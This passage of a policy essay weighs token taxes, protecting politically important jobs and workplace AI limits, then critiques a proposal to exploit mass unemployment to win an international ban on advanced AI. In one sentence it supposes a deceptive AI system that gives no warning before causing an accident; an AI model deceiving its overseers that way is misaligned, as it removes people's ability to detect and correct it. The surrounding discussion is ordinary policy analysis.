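| Keeping people in certain jobs | Protects those jobs | May help, for example with weapons | Helps |
| Limits on AI at work, but not on research | Helps while they last | Little effect, or makes it worse | Delays it |
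| Ban on more powerful AI | Leaves present systems in use | Helps, if countries enforce it | Helps |

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text they process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends it against both job loss and gradual disempowerment, and says governments should pass it before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. The tax could pay for retraining or a basic income. But a government that depended on it would be in much the same position as an oil state, with an interest in more AI rather than more workers. To protect people's power as well as their income, the law would also have to give them control over the money and make that control hard for a later government to remove.

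Whittlestone suggests that people should perhaps keep certain jobs because they carry power in politics, the economy and infrastructure. Examples might include judges, soldiers and power grid operators. This could conflict with ordinary job protection, which would normally prioritise the workers who stand to lose most. A call-centre worker with no savings may need help more than a judge does, but replacing judges with AI would do more to weaken human control.

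Limits on AI at work could also conflict with efforts to reduce existential risk. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if governments restricted the use of AI but allowed research to continue, investors could keep funding stronger models while lobbying against the restrictions. Companies might then release very capable systems all at once, causing a sudden wave of unemployment when people had little experience of using them. This is a serious objection to restricting AI only in the workplace, but not to unemployment pay.

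### Using anger over automation to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred want to use concern about job loss to reduce existential risk. Cappelen and colleagues consider an accident a plausible route to a ban, but Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents can be relied on. Companies could dismiss a small one as a technical fault, a large one might come too late to help, and a deceptive system might give no warning. They think mass job loss is more likely to lead to a ban, because it is harder to dismiss and would affect millions of people. Unions and threatened businesses could then press governments for an international ban on advanced AI research, which would also reduce existential risk.

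For this to work, the job losses have to be fast. If they come slowly, some workers find new jobs, governments make small concessions, and others blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, including labour protections and a universal basic income.

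The obvious objection is that this strategy harms people without their consent for the sake of a ban that may never come. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it is "ethically dubious", but think it better than letting accidents happen. They argue that society generally allows firms to replace workers with machines because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

That defence doesn't fit their plan. It justifies the harm to workers by the long-run benefits of automation, but the plan uses that harm to stop much of the technology that would bring those benefits. A firm that automates also isn't trying to make its former workers suffer, whereas a campaigner who blocks their unemployment pay to keep them angry is using their suffering as a tool. The plan might have to be secret too, because workers would be unlikely to trust allies who had helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred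 suggest that some people could speed up automation while others built the coalition, but they leave open whether the two groups could coordinate in secret.

The plan could also increase the danger. They acknowledge that mass unemployment might leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, and raise tensions between countries that would have to agree on a ban. If unions won, they might also want to stop alignment research, for fear that it would lead back to the systems that had replaced their members.

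The plan depends on large numbers of workers losing their jobs at once, but the best payroll evidence so far suggests that employers are instead hiring fewer young people. A graduate who never gets an interview has no former colleagues to organise with, and may not know that AI had anything to do with it.

Campaigners can work with unions without making anyone's life worse. They could support better unemployment pay and limits on dangerous research, and tell workers honestly why they want both.
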